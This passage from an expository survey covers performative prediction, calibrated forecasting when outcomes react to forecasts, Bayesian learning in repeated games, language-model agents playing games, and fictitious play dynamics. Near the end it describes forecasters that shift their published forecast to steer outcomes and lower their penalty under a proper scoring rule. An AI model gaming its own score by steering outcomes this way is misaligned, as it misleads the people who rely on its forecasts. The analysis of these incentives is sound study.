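Each person has known features x, such as age or school grades. The predictor announces a probability p, and the outcome y then depends in any way on x and p. The procedure has three steps:

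1. Run the online method on n people in turn. For each person it produces a function from features to forecasts, announces that function's forecast, observes the outcome and updates its record.
2. Save all n functions.
3. For each new person, choose one of the saved functions at random, with equal probability, and announce its forecast.

The online method keeps its accumulated error small no matter how the outcomes arise, even when they are reactions to its own forecasts. Choosing one of the saved functions at random reproduces the average error of that run, so the guarantee also holds for the new predictor.

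Perdomo measures the error with tests. A test c gives a weight between −1 and 1 to every combination of features x and forecast p, and the predictor passes if the average of c(x, p)(p − y) is close to zero, where y is the outcome. A test that gives weight 1 to everybody checks whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, which is the only condition forecasts had to meet in the 1954 papers. A test that gives weight 1 to women and 0 to men checks the same thing among women.

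For a finite collection of tests C, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every test in the collection is at most

Regret(n)/n + 4√((log |C| + log(1/δ))/n).

Here Regret(n) is the largest total error the online method can accumulate on any of the tests over n people, |C| is the number of tests, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The second term allows for chance variation in the people and outcomes observed. If the tests vary continuously with the forecast, the method of Vovk and colleagues has a regret of at most √(n|C|). With ten tests, a million people and a 1 percent chance of failure, the first term is 0.0032 and the second is 0.0105, so every test result is within about 0.014 of zero.

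The bound doesn't require people's responses to vary smoothly with the forecast. Earlier methods for finding stable predictive models generally required this, which excluded thresholds such as the Wisconsin schools' cutoff. Perdomo gives a simple example that shows why the predictor has to randomize. The event happens with probability p + 0.01 after a forecast p of up to 0.5, and with probability p − 0.01 after any higher forecast, so every definite forecast is wrong by 0.01. But a predictor that chooses with equal probability between 0.5 and a value very slightly above it is 0.01 too low half the time and 0.01 too high the other half, so it is right on average.

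### Which tests a public forecast can pass

In Perdomo's setting the draw is public, because each person's outcome can depend on the number actually announced. The predictor can therefore be calibrated only in the pooled sense. The guarantee covers any finite set of tests that is fixed in advance and whose weights change continuously with the forecast. The weights can depend on the features in any way, including discontinuously.

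The threshold response, in which the event happens exactly when the announced forecast is below one half, shows why the tests must be continuous in the forecast. Suppose one test counts only forecasts below one half and another counts only the rest. Every forecast is wrong by at least 0.5, and at least half of all forecasts fall under one of the tests, so that test must show an average error of at least 0.25 over all days. No public forecaster can avoid this, even by randomizing. If it alternates between 0.49 and 0.51, the event follows every forecast of 0.49 and none of the forecasts of 0.51, so anyone who looks at the two groups separately can see the error.

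Moving the forecasts closer together helps against continuous tests, but not against tests that jump at one half. For example, a test's weight might fall in a straight line from 1 at a forecast of 0.49 to 0 at 0.51. A forecaster who alternates between 0.49 and 0.51 then has an average error of about 0.26. If the forecaster alternates between 0.4999 and 0.5001 instead, the two forecasts get nearly equal weights, 0.505 and 0.495, and the average error is only 0.0025. For any continuous test, however steep, some pair of forecasts is close enough together to pass. Vovk and colleagues add that an observer who can measure forecasts only to a limited precision cannot detect the failure either.

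However, an agent that uses a threshold makes the sharp distinction that the tests leave out. A school with a cutoff at one half treats students at 0.4999 and 0.5001 differently, and forecasts near the cutoff are badly misleading for it. Foster and Hart reply that a decision maker near its cutoff loses little by choosing either action, so it can switch from one to the other gradually, for instance by randomizing. Small differences between forecasts then hardly affect what it does. This works for a traveler deciding whether to take an umbrella, and perhaps for the school, but not for an agent that wants to prove the forecast wrong, since that agent gains by reacting to the smallest difference it can see.

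### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

A forecaster may pass every achievable test and still be of little use. In Perdomo's example with the 0.01 gap, the randomized predictor passes every continuous test to any desired accuracy. But its forecasts are always about one half, and the event happens about half the time. Its average squared error is 1/4, the same as the variance of a fair coin toss, so the forecasts explain none of the variation in the outcomes.

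A forecaster who always announces 0 does far better. The event then happens 1 percent of the time, and the average squared error is 0.01. Always announcing 1 works equally well. Both forecasts are miscalibrated by 0.01, but each is right 99 percent of the time.

The randomized predictor looks good only if it is judged by the outcomes it brought about. Perdomo proves that calibrated predictors are always stable in this sense, meaning that if a predictor passes the right tests, no rival in a chosen class would have had a noticeably lower squared error on the same outcomes. For example, when half the events happen and nothing distinguishes them in advance, no constant forecast does better than a constant forecast of one half. This comparison leaves out the outcomes that a different forecast would have produced.

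Calibration may also fail to give users the kind of forecast they need. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) considers forecasters who announce a set of outcomes that should contain the true one with, say, 90 percent probability. A predictor can be perfectly calibrated for every group of people and still produce no useful sets, because calibration does not determine which outcomes to exclude.

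## Can rational agents learn to predict each other?

A calibrated forecaster only has to match frequencies, but a player in a game has to respond well to its particular opponent. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that rational players can learn to do this from experience, provided their initial beliefs don't rule out what their opponents are actually doing. Game theorists have argued ever since about whether that condition can hold.

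### A grain of truth

In Kalai and Lehrer's model, the same players repeat a game indefinitely and see all past actions. Each player knows its own payoffs but not the others'. A strategy specifies a player's action, or the probability of each action, after every possible history. Each player starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy an opponent might use, and updates it by Bayes' rule. The player always follows the strategy with the highest expected payoff, giving later rounds less weight.

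A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the opponents actually use. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young summarize the result that players with such priors learn to predict each other with probability one.

Suppose, for example, that the opponent's strategy is deterministic and the player's prior gives it probability 1/1024. Then the probability the player gives to the opponent's whole sequence of actions can never fall below 1/1024. This probability is the product of the probabilities the player gave to each action in turn, so it falls by at least half in every round where the player gave the actual action a probability of one half or less. There can be at most ten such rounds, however long the game lasts. Meulemans and colleagues give the general version, in which the expected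 total error over all rounds is at most the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the prior probability of the truth.

Players who predict accurately and respond optimally must end up close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They may still have wrong beliefs about what would follow an action they never take, because they see no evidence about it. Kalai and Lehrer showed that, despite these errors, play is nearly the same as in some Nash equilibrium when every player sees all actions and knows its own payoffs. When players have less information, the errors can be harmful. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that believes any change of policy would be catastrophic, so it never tests the belief and keeps a poor policy forever.

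Kalai and Lehrer gave an example in which the condition holds. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the players have beliefs about a list of strategies. Each strategy cooperates until a chosen round, or until the opponent defects if that happens sooner, and then defects forever. A player who is fairly sure that its opponent will first defect in round 10 does best to start defecting in round 9, which is another strategy on the list. Players who expect their opponents to use strategies on the list therefore always choose from it themselves. But the list is very short, and both players know the game.

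### Why the condition is hard to meet

Foster and Young show that a broad prior can easily exclude how the other player actually behaves. Suppose each player in matching pennies believes that the other tosses a coin of fixed but unknown bias every round, and considers every possible bias. A player's estimate of the bias will almost never be exactly one half, so its best response is nearly always to play heads for sure or tails for sure. Each player therefore switches between certain heads and certain tails from round to round, which neither prior allowed for.

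Adding the missing strategy to the prior does not solve the problem, as Meulemans and colleagues explain. If player 2 adds player 1's actual strategy to its prior, player 2's best response may change to one that player 1 has not considered. Player 1 then has to add that strategy, which may change player 1's best response, and so on. The players need a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set, which makes it a kind of fixed point. The set of all strategies would qualify, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each of its members positive probability.

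In papers of 1997 and 2005, John Nachbar proved that in many games no reasonable set will do. Wyeth and colleagues restate his result as a conflict between four requirements:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- Diversity: if the set contains a strategy, it also contains simple variations, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- Purity: for every strategy that randomizes, the set contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the first gives more than some minimum probability.
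- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best response within the set.

The conflict arises in games where no action is always at least as good as the others, and where a player who knew the opponent's mixed strategy, whatever it was, could get more by responding to it than any single action guarantees. Matching pennies is such a game, since neither heads nor tails guarantees a win, but a player who knows the opponent's odds of choosing each can win at least half the time.

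The reason resembles Ismael's box. Suppose Matcher follows a deterministic strategy from the set. Diversity means that the set also contains a strategy for Mismatcher that does the same calculation and plays the opposite. By learnability, Matcher must learn to predict this opponent, and if it also responded well, it would win nearly every round. But Matcher loses every round, so its strategy is not a good response. Letting Matcher randomize does not help, because purity means that the set also contains a deterministic strategy to which the same argument applies.

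### Private prizes and exact ties

Nachbar's theorem limits which beliefs players can hold together. Foster and Young's theorem allows any beliefs, any way of learning and any degree of patience, and adds uncertainty about payoffs. In their version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins fell. Each player's tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range before the first round, never change, and are hidden from the other player.

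Foster and Young start from matching pennies. If both players foresee any definite pair of actions, one of them will want to switch. The players can therefore predict each other well only if at least one of them randomizes.

A rational player randomizes only if its two actions are equally good. In the earlier version where Mismatcher gets a private bonus for playing heads, a bonus of 3 cents leaves it indifferent only if it expects Matcher to play heads with probability exactly 0.515. It always plays tails if that probability is 0.516 and always plays heads if it is 0.514.

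Such a tie has probability zero. Matcher cannot see Mismatcher's bonus, so Matcher's behavior cannot depend on it. Mismatcher's prediction therefore depends only on its initial beliefs and the public record. After any given number of rounds, only finitely many records, and therefore predictions, are possible. Each prediction produces a tie for just one size of bonus. Even across all rounds, a bonus drawn from a continuous range has probability zero of equaling any of these values. So neither player ever mixes, and in every round at least one of them makes a bad prediction.

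James Jordan first used this argument in 1993, for players who care only about the current round. Patient players are harder to deal with, because they might respond to each other's past actions in ways that are predictable without any randomizing. Foster and Young rule this out in several steps:

1. Suppose both players predict each other well over a long run of rounds. One player's gain is nearly the other's loss, so they cannot both correctly expect to come out ahead. Each can also avoid losing on average by tossing a fair coin. Both must therefore expect to roughly break even.
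2. If one player were almost certain to play heads in the next round, the other would foresee it and expect a clear gain. So both players must mix in every round of the run.
3. A player that mixes throughout the run must be indifferent between playing heads in all of those rounds and playing tails in all of them.
4. Over a long enough run, raising the player's payoffs from heads steadily raises the value of the first plan relative to the second. The plans can be equal at only one level of those payoffs, and a continuous draw hits that level with probability zero.

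The theorem covers every finite two-player zero-sum game in which all equilibria mix over all actions, after small private changes to the payoffs. With probability one, some player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium, even if the definition of success allows occasional errors. Foster and Young add that if the private changes follow a normal distribution, these failures have some chance of occurring in any finite game, because large changes can make the game resemble matching pennies.

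Harsanyi's explanation of mixed strategies relies on small private preferences of this kind. In a single round against a stranger, its odds are right on average over all possible opponents. In a repeated game, the opponent's tastes are fixed, so that average can be a poor prediction of the actual opponent. Foster and Young point out that even the best possible beliefs, which correctly use everything play has revealed, fail against almost all opponents. An outside observer who only counts heads and tails might still find that the totals match an equilibrium.

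The result depends heavily on the players being perfectly rational. A player with a 3-cent bonus whose opponent plays heads half the time would lose only 1.5 cents a round by tossing a fair coin. If both players accepted losses of this size, each could correctly predict the other's odds. Foster and Young's players cannot do this because they stop randomizing whenever one action has even a slightly higher expected payoff.

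### A set of strategies that contains its own best responses

Wyeth and colleagues construct a large set of strategies that meets Kalai and Lehrer's condition. It contains every strategy that a program can carry out with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs and may randomize when a probability exactly equals the threshold. This includes every strategy that an ordinary program can compute.

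The proof has to show that a player's best response to its beliefs about the set is also in the set. If the game is computable and the opponents' strategies are programs with access to the oracle, the game and the opponents together form another such program. The player can use the oracle to choose its best action, as in one-round games, so its optimal strategy is also a program with access to the oracle.

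The agent's belief must be a program as well. An agent that does not know its opponent's strategy treats the opponent as a weighted mixture of all strategies in the set. This mixture is simple to write as a program if the weights are computable and add up to 1. But theorists often prefer weights that favor simpler programs, which a computer can only approximate from below and which may add up to less than 1. Wyeth and colleagues handle these weights with a program that queries the oracle for the probability the program itself gave to the history so far. The program uses this to compute the probability of the next action, and the oracle assigns any missing probability. If a strategy has weight w, the resulting belief gives any sequence of actions at least w times the probability that the strategy gives it, which is enough for a grain of truth.

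Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies to any computable repeated game. Bayesian players who know the game but not each other's strategies eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. They randomize even though each has some deterministic best response, because that response may lie outside the set.

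The second main result concerns players who don't know the game, or even that other players exist. Ordinary Bayesian players can fail here because they may think it too dangerous to explore. Wyeth and colleagues instead have players use Thompson sampling. Each player draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were real. The player draws again once the remaining rounds carry only a small share of the weight that the future had at the last draw. If each round counts 99 percent as much as the one before, this weight takes 69 rounds to halve and 459 to fall to 1 percent. The required share shrinks over time, so the periods between draws get longer. In any computable game, the probability that each player is within a given margin of its best response then approaches 1.

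Wyeth and colleagues explain why none of this contradicts the impossibility theorems. Their set of strategies violates Nachbar's purity requirement, though it meets his other three. To show the violation, they list all programs and define a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about whether program number t is more likely than not to play heads. The strategy plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Any deterministic strategy in the set is some program on the list, and in the round with that program's number, the contrary strategy is certain to choose a different action. Purity would require some deterministic strategy in the set to be able to take the contrary strategy's place, and none can.

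Foster and Young's theorem is compatible with this one because payoffs in this framework must be computable, which rules out changing them by arbitrary real numbers. There are only countably many computable payoffs, so a draw from a continuous range has probability zero of producing one. Wyeth and colleagues attribute the exact ties to the oracle's freedom to fill in probabilities for programs that never stop, which is enough to make the values of two actions exactly equal.

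The restriction to computable payoffs matters little for AI agents, since any payoff that a computer stores is computable. The oracle is a much stronger assumption. It adjusts all the players' beliefs together so that ties occur where an equilibrium requires them. Two programs that form their beliefs separately, by ordinary computation, would reach an exact tie only by luck.

### Agents that also predict themselves

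The players described so far form beliefs about others and then freely choose their own actions. Meulemans and colleagues study "embedded" Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses, called universes, cover the agent's own behavior along with everything else. An embedded agent predicts its own next action the same way it predicts its opponent's. Its action can then be evidence about what a similar agent is doing at the same moment, even though neither action causes the other.

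Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical copies of an agent. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The agents do not know that they are copies. Each assigns probability α to the other running the same strategy, and 1 − α to the other's strategy being drawn independently from the prior. For simplicity, each agent cares only about the current round.

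If the other agent is a copy, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. If it is independent, defecting gains 1 whatever it does. The agent therefore cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Let m be the prior probability that a strategy would defect in every round so far against an opponent that also defects. After that many rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

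α / (α + (1 − α)m).

Suppose α is 0.1. If 12.5 percent of strategies in the prior would defect three times in a row, this formula gives a 47 percent probability after three rounds that the agents are copies, and both defect again. If only 8 percent would defect four times in a row, the probability after four rounds is 58 percent. Both agents then cooperate from the fifth round on, because each further match raises the probability that they are copies. But if more than one ninth of the prior goes to strategies that always defect against a defector, the agents never stop defecting. Meulemans and colleagues expect agents that prefer simple hypotheses to have a fairly large α, because describing two identical agents takes about half as much code as describing two different ones of similar complexity.

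Embedded agents evaluate an action by what they would expect to happen if they learned that they had chosen it, an approach philosophers call evidential decision theory. The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues proposed follow causal decision theory instead.

Embedded agents in repeated games approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a "subjective embedded equilibrium" if their priors contain a grain of truth and never rule out any of their own actions. In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and its beliefs match everything that actually happens. Mutual cooperation between copies of the same agent is one such equilibrium. If the agents treat their own actions as independent of the others', the result is close to an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter "embedded equilibrium", in which all agents use the same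 method to judge what would have happened if one of them had acted differently.

The subjective concept allows some odd outcomes because the agents never test their beliefs about actions they don't take. In matching pennies, suppose both players always choose heads, and Mismatcher is convinced that if it had chosen tails, Matcher would have too. Mismatcher then sees no reason to switch, and nothing it observes contradicts its belief. The definite prediction that both choose heads is therefore consistent, even though the game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. This is possible only because Mismatcher wrongly believes it would lose either way. Between real copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the corresponding belief that the other player would make the same choice is correct.

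### Language models that guess the opponent's strategy

In 2022 the economist Thomas Norman found another way around Nachbar's result. He argued that players only need to predict well along the path that their own best responses produce, not after every possible history. This makes learning possible in many games, but not in those that Norman called MM*.

A game is MM* if, for every player, the first of two amounts is smaller than the second. The first is the most the player can get by committing to a definite action, if the opponent then picks whichever of its own best responses is worst for the player. The second is the least the player can get when it responds optimally to an opponent's mixed strategy. In matching pennies with a one-dollar prize, the first amount is 0 and the second is 50 cents, so learning remains impossible. In the coordination game, the first is a dollar and the second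 is 50 cents, so learning is possible.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) builds on Norman's work to prove a convergence theorem for language models with no special training in games. Kang argues that such models do not reliably choose the action with the highest expected payoff, and that their behavior is closer to random sampling from their beliefs. In Kang's procedure, the agent samples one hypothesis about the opponent's strategy according to the probabilities it currently assigns, then chooses the best plan against that hypothesis.

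Responding to a single guess is usually worse than responding to the whole belief. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, Kang shows that the loss is at most the probability that two independent draws from the agent's beliefs would differ. Suppose an agent in the coordination game is 90 percent sure that the other will always play heads, and otherwise expects tails. Always playing heads gives it an expected payoff of 0.90. If it samples a guess instead, it plays heads 90 percent of the time and expects 0.82, so it loses 0.08, which is within the bound of 0.18. As evidence accumulates and the agent becomes more certain, the loss goes to zero, and Kang proves that play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game.

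The theorem needs several assumptions. The game must not be MM*, which rules out matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. Each agent chooses among a finite set of hypotheses, which must include the opponent's real strategy. The evidence must eventually eliminate every hypothesis that would call for a different response, and the agents must carry out the plans they select. The hardest assumption to accept is that the set includes the opponent's real strategy, because the opponent is also an agent that samples and responds. A set of simple strategies includes such an agent's strategy only if the agent happens to behave like one of them. Kang assumes that the real strategy is included, a condition called a grain of truth, which Wyeth and colleagues worked to construct.

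Kang also analyzes a simpler method in which the agent predicts the opponent's single most likely next action and responds to that. If all players do this and learn to predict each other, they eventually play a pure Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. Matching pennies has no pure Nash equilibrium, so players using this method can never all learn to predict each other in that game.

Kang had copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, play each other in five repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about sales promotions. Each pairing ran 20 times for at least 200 rounds, after which each round had a 75 percent chance of leading to another. Kang compared the plain model, the method of predicting one action, and the sampling procedure. The theory implies that predicting one action is often enough to reach some equilibrium, but that cooperation backed by the threat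 of later punishment requires planning against a whole strategy. Kang reports that the simulations confirmed this. However, Kang designed the sampling agents' menus so that a wrong hypothesis's first wrong prediction would expose it, and all five games have equilibria in definite actions. The experiments therefore support the theorem where its assumptions hold, but they do not test the games on which the skeptics base their case.

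### Beliefs that do not need to contain the truth

Another response is to drop the grain-of-truth assumption. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, replaces each hypothesis with a set of probability distributions. The agent judges a plan by its expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set. A hypothesis can then describe part of an opponent's behavior and leave the rest unspecified.

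For example, Mismatcher might hypothesize that Matcher plays heads in every even-numbered round, with no claim about the odd ones. This can be true even if Matcher's full strategy is far too complicated for any prior Mismatcher could hold. If it is true, Mismatcher can play tails in even rounds and toss a private coin in odd ones, which wins three quarters of the time on average, whatever Matcher does in the odd rounds.

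An agent can secure a payoff without predicting its opponent. In matching pennies, it loses little by not predicting, because tossing a coin gives it its equilibrium payoff. In the coordination game, tossing a coin again guarantees the agent 50 cents, but the two players could get a dollar each by learning what to expect from each other.

### Where the two sides part

Researchers in this debate accept Kalai and Lehrer's theorem but disagree about whether anything can fit the players' beliefs to each other's actual strategies before play begins. Foster and Young assume that nothing does. Their players have only their own preferences, their initial beliefs and the public record to go on, and the opponent's exact payoffs can be anything in a continuous range. Wyeth and colleagues assume a shared oracle that has already made the players' beliefs compatible, and Kang assumes a menu that already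 includes the opponent's strategy. Copies of one AI model might start with something like this in common, but two programs from unrelated developers would need another source for it.

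## Are mixed predictions stable?

Two programs that have learned to predict each other correctly may not keep doing so. In the coordination game, players who have settled on "both heads" return to it after small errors. If one player starts playing tails 10 percent of the time, heads is still the better choice for both, and the player who drifted loses 10 cents a round until it stops.

Matching pennies has no such pull. If Matcher drifts from 50 percent heads to 55 percent, it loses nothing as long as Mismatcher keeps choosing evenly, so it has no reason to go back. Once Mismatcher notices, its best response is to play tails every time, a much larger change than Matcher's drift, and the cycle of best responses starts again.

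### Fictitious play

Whether the cycle dies out depends on how the agents learn. One of the oldest learning rules is fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. Each player counts how often the opponent has played each action and plays a best response to those frequencies (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026, *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*).

Suppose both players start with heads, and a player whose counts are tied repeats its last choice. In round 2, Matcher has seen one heads and plays heads again, while Mismatcher has also seen one heads and switches to tails. After round 3, Matcher has seen one heads and two tails, so it switches to tails. The first 57 rounds go like this:

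| Rounds | Matcher | Mismatcher | Winner | Matcher's share of heads so far | Mismatcher's share of heads so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | Matcher | 100% | 100% |
| 2–3 | Heads | Tails | Mismatcher | 100% | 33% |
| 4–7 | Tails | Tails | Matcher | 43% | 14% |
| 8–13 | Tails | Heads | Mismatcher | 23% | 54% |
| 14–21 | Heads | Heads | Matcher | 52% | 71% |
| 22–31 | Heads | Tails | Mismatcher | 68% | 48% |
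| 32–43 | Tails | Tails | Matcher | 49% | 35% |
| 44–57 | Tails | Heads | Mismatcher | 37% | 51% |

From round 2 on, each stretch is two rounds longer than the last. The whole record grows faster than the stretches do, so the swings in the averages shrink. Matcher's share of heads next peaks at 60 percent in round 91, then falls to a low of 41 percent in round 133. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game.

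The choices never look random. Assuming that Matcher would repeat its last action would have given the right prediction in 53 of the 56 rounds after the first. A probability of one half is therefore a poor prediction of the next round, even though it comes to match how often each action has been played overall.

The averages can also settle very slowly. In matching pennies, the swings shrink roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so making them ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that this rate holds in all zero-sum games. An early counterexample relied on breaking ties in the worst possible way, but *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a game with ten actions per player and no ties after the first round in which a tenfold improvement takes a thousand times as many rounds. Abernethy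 and colleagues then proved that the rate can be arbitrarily slow. In one of their games, with 20 actions per player, the same improvement takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

Outside zero-sum games, the averages may never settle. Lloyd Shapley gave the classic example in 1964. In a simple version, two players each choose A, B or C. Row wins a dollar by choosing the same letter as Column, and Column wins a dollar by choosing the letter after Row's (A comes after C). In the only equilibrium, both choose each letter with probability 1/3. If both start with A and follow the same rules as before, Row plays A for 3 rounds, B for 11, C for 31, A for 73 and B for 164. Each run is eventually a little more than twice as long as the last, so when a run ends it makes up more than half of all rounds so far. The share of A among Row's choices eventually swings between about 13 and 59 percent, and these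 swings never shrink.

### Players who do not know each other's payoffs

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) found that such cycles can result from what the players know, not just from the learning rule they use. They call a rule for adjusting strategies uncoupled if each player's adjustments can depend on everyone's current strategies and on its own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. They showed that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule without any other memory of the past reaches equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

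One of their proofs uses a three-player version of matching pennies from the economist James Jordan. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. If each player gets 1 for succeeding, the only equilibrium is for all three to play heads half the time.

Suppose player 1 drifts to 51 percent heads while the others stay at 50. These odds are the equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which player 3 gets about 1.04 instead of 1 for playing heads when player 1 plays tails. (As in the asymmetric version of matching pennies, a player's equilibrium odds depend on another player's payoffs.) A rule that finds the equilibrium of every game must leave player 1 at 51 percent in that game. But player 1 cannot see player 3's payoffs, so it cannot tell the two games apart and must also stay at 51 percent in the original game.

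No player corrects its own drift, so any correction has to come from the others' reactions. Near the equilibrium, a small error is a combination of three patterns, each of which grows or shrinks at its own rate. These rates add up to the sum of the players' self-correction rates, which is zero, so the patterns cannot all shrink.

Hart and Mas-Colell contrast this with Aumann and Brandenburger's observation that rational players who know everyone's strategies and their own payoffs are already in equilibrium. An uncoupled rule uses the same information, but that information is not enough to lead the players to equilibrium.

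In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell found that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can almost surely reach a pure equilibrium if the game has one. This result does not apply to matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium.

### A game whose equilibria form a loop

Knowing everyone's payoffs does not always help either. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) presents a game with three actions for each player in which no continuous rule for setting the players' next strategies from their current ones converges to exactly the set of equilibria, whatever the players know.

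The equilibria of this game form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of possible predictions, and that space has no hole. A solid disk cannot be pulled onto its rim without tearing. For a similar reason, if a rule holds play at the loop, play never reaches the loop from some starting points.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that this result is narrow. The game is degenerate, meaning it depends on numerical coincidences that almost all games lack. The theorem also uses a demanding definition of convergence, under which the rule must treat all the equilibria on the loop alike. A rule that heads straight for one chosen equilibrium would reach it from any starting point, but it would move away from the other equilibria.

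Milionis and colleagues partly answer the first point. They prove a similar result for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. The result holds for a range of games near the original one, and their numerical work suggests that the allowed gain can be as large as 9 percent of the payoff range. But their theorems do not apply to rules that randomize or use the history of play, and most practical learning methods do one or both.

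### Best responses to calibrated forecasts

Calibrated forecasts use the history of play, and players who act on them can do better. The outcome depends on whether the players share the forecasts.

If each player has its own forecasts, play approaches a correlated equilibrium. This is a joint random draw of all the players' actions in which a player who learns only its own action has no reason to change it. The usual example is a traffic light, which shows green to one driver and red to the other, and neither gains by disobeying. If the drivers tossed separate coins instead, both would sometimes drive into the crossing.

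Foster and Vohra proved in 1997 that if each player best-responds to calibrated forecasts of the others, the joint record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. If Matcher's forecasts were calibrated, they matched Mismatcher's actual frequencies in the rounds where they led Matcher to play heads, so Matcher could not have gained on average by playing tails in those rounds. The same holds for every action of every player, which is the definition of a correlated equilibrium. Each player can use its own forecasting method without consulting the others, but the result applies only to averages over many rounds.

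Foster and Hart get a stronger result by having all players run the same deterministic method, so that everyone has the same forecast of everyone's odds. Each player then plays a best response, smoothed so that it varies continuously with the forecast. For example, Matcher could raise its probability of heads steadily from 0 to 1 as the forecast for Mismatcher goes from 45 to 55 percent heads. If the forecast is right, this smoothing costs Matcher an average of at most 1.25 cents a round. Foster and Hart prove that the players' odds are then close to a Nash equilibrium in all but a small fraction of rounds.

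Let g(c) be the odds that the players use after a forecast c. The proof relies on the fact that, if g is continuous, a continuously calibrated forecaster makes forecasts for which g(c) is close to c nearly all the time. Since g(c) is nearly a best response to c, it is then nearly a best response to itself.

Each player still needs to know only its own payoffs. This does not contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, because the forecasting method remembers past rounds and play only has to be near equilibrium most of the time. But the players must agree on the method before the game. If they randomized their forecasts separately, they would act on different ones, and the proof would fail. Foster and Hart suggest that the players could instead randomize in public, or get their forecasts from a "central bureau of statistics". They also cite a rule of thumb that coordination has to be part of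 either the equilibrium itself, as with traffic lights, or the process that leads to it. Two programs from unrelated developers could meet this requirement by subscribing to the same forecaster.

### Retraining a public forecast

A public forecast can also be correct without being stable. The usual way to correct one is retraining. The forecaster uses a model, collects the data that result, fits a new model to those data, and repeats. *Performative Prediction*, the 2020 paper, gives a condition for this to work in terms of three quantities:

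- ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model.
- β limits how fast the slope of the error measure can change as the model or the data change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the error measure.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ.

For a forecast of one number with squared error, β and γ are both 2, so ε has to be below 1, which means the outcome must move less than the forecast does. Suppose again that a forecast of p makes an event happen with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. A forecaster who starts at 0.9 moves to 0.82, then 0.756, and is within 0.01 of the correct forecast of 1/2 after 17 rounds.

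In the gradual version of Scriven's poll, the candidate's support falls by 2.5 points for each point that the forecast rises from 49 to 51 percent, so the condition fails and retraining alternates between 52 and 47 percent. The forecaster can fix this by moving only part of the way toward each new result. Starting at 52 and moving a quarter of the way each time, it would publish 50.75, 49.97 and 49.87, the last of which is very close to the consistent forecast of 49.86.

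*Performative Prediction* also shows that retraining can fail if any one of the paper's assumptions does not hold. In one counterexample, the error measure has no curvature, so the expected error is a straight line and the best model is always at one end of the range. Retraining then jumps between the two ends forever, however weakly the data respond to the model. Best responses in matching pennies jump for the same reason, and Foster and Hart's smoothed responses remove the jump.

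### Forecasters that try to maximize their score

Retraining takes the latest data as given, but a forecaster that considers how its forecast will change the outcome usually has a reason to avoid the fixed point, even under a proper scoring rule.

This can happen even if the forecast has only a modest influence. Suppose a forecast of p makes an event happen with probability 0.21 + 0.3p, and the penalty is the squared error. The only consistent forecast is 30 percent, with an expected penalty of 0.21. A forecast of 15 percent makes the event happen 25.5 percent of the time, so it is off by more than 10 points, but its expected penalty is only 0.201. The forecaster gains by lowering its forecast because, near the consistent forecast, a small misreport by itself adds almost nothing to the expected penalty, while making the event less likely also makes it easier to predict.

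*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* measured this effect in 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen linear responses. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the probabilities it brought about and 0.15 away from the consistent forecast.

For events with two outcomes, if the forecast's influence has a known limit, a scoring rule can be designed to bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a correct one. But such a rule can make accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. If the event's probability shifts by 0.8 percentage points for each point of change in the forecast, and the permitted error is about one percentage point, the rule makes accuracy roughly 12,000 times as important near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee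 forecasts this close.

It is easier to change what the forecaster optimizes. If it chooses each forecast to fit outcomes it treats as fixed, as in retraining, it has no incentive to steer them. Traders in a prediction market similarly have little incentive to steer outcomes if each is too small to influence the price much.

### Several consistent predictions

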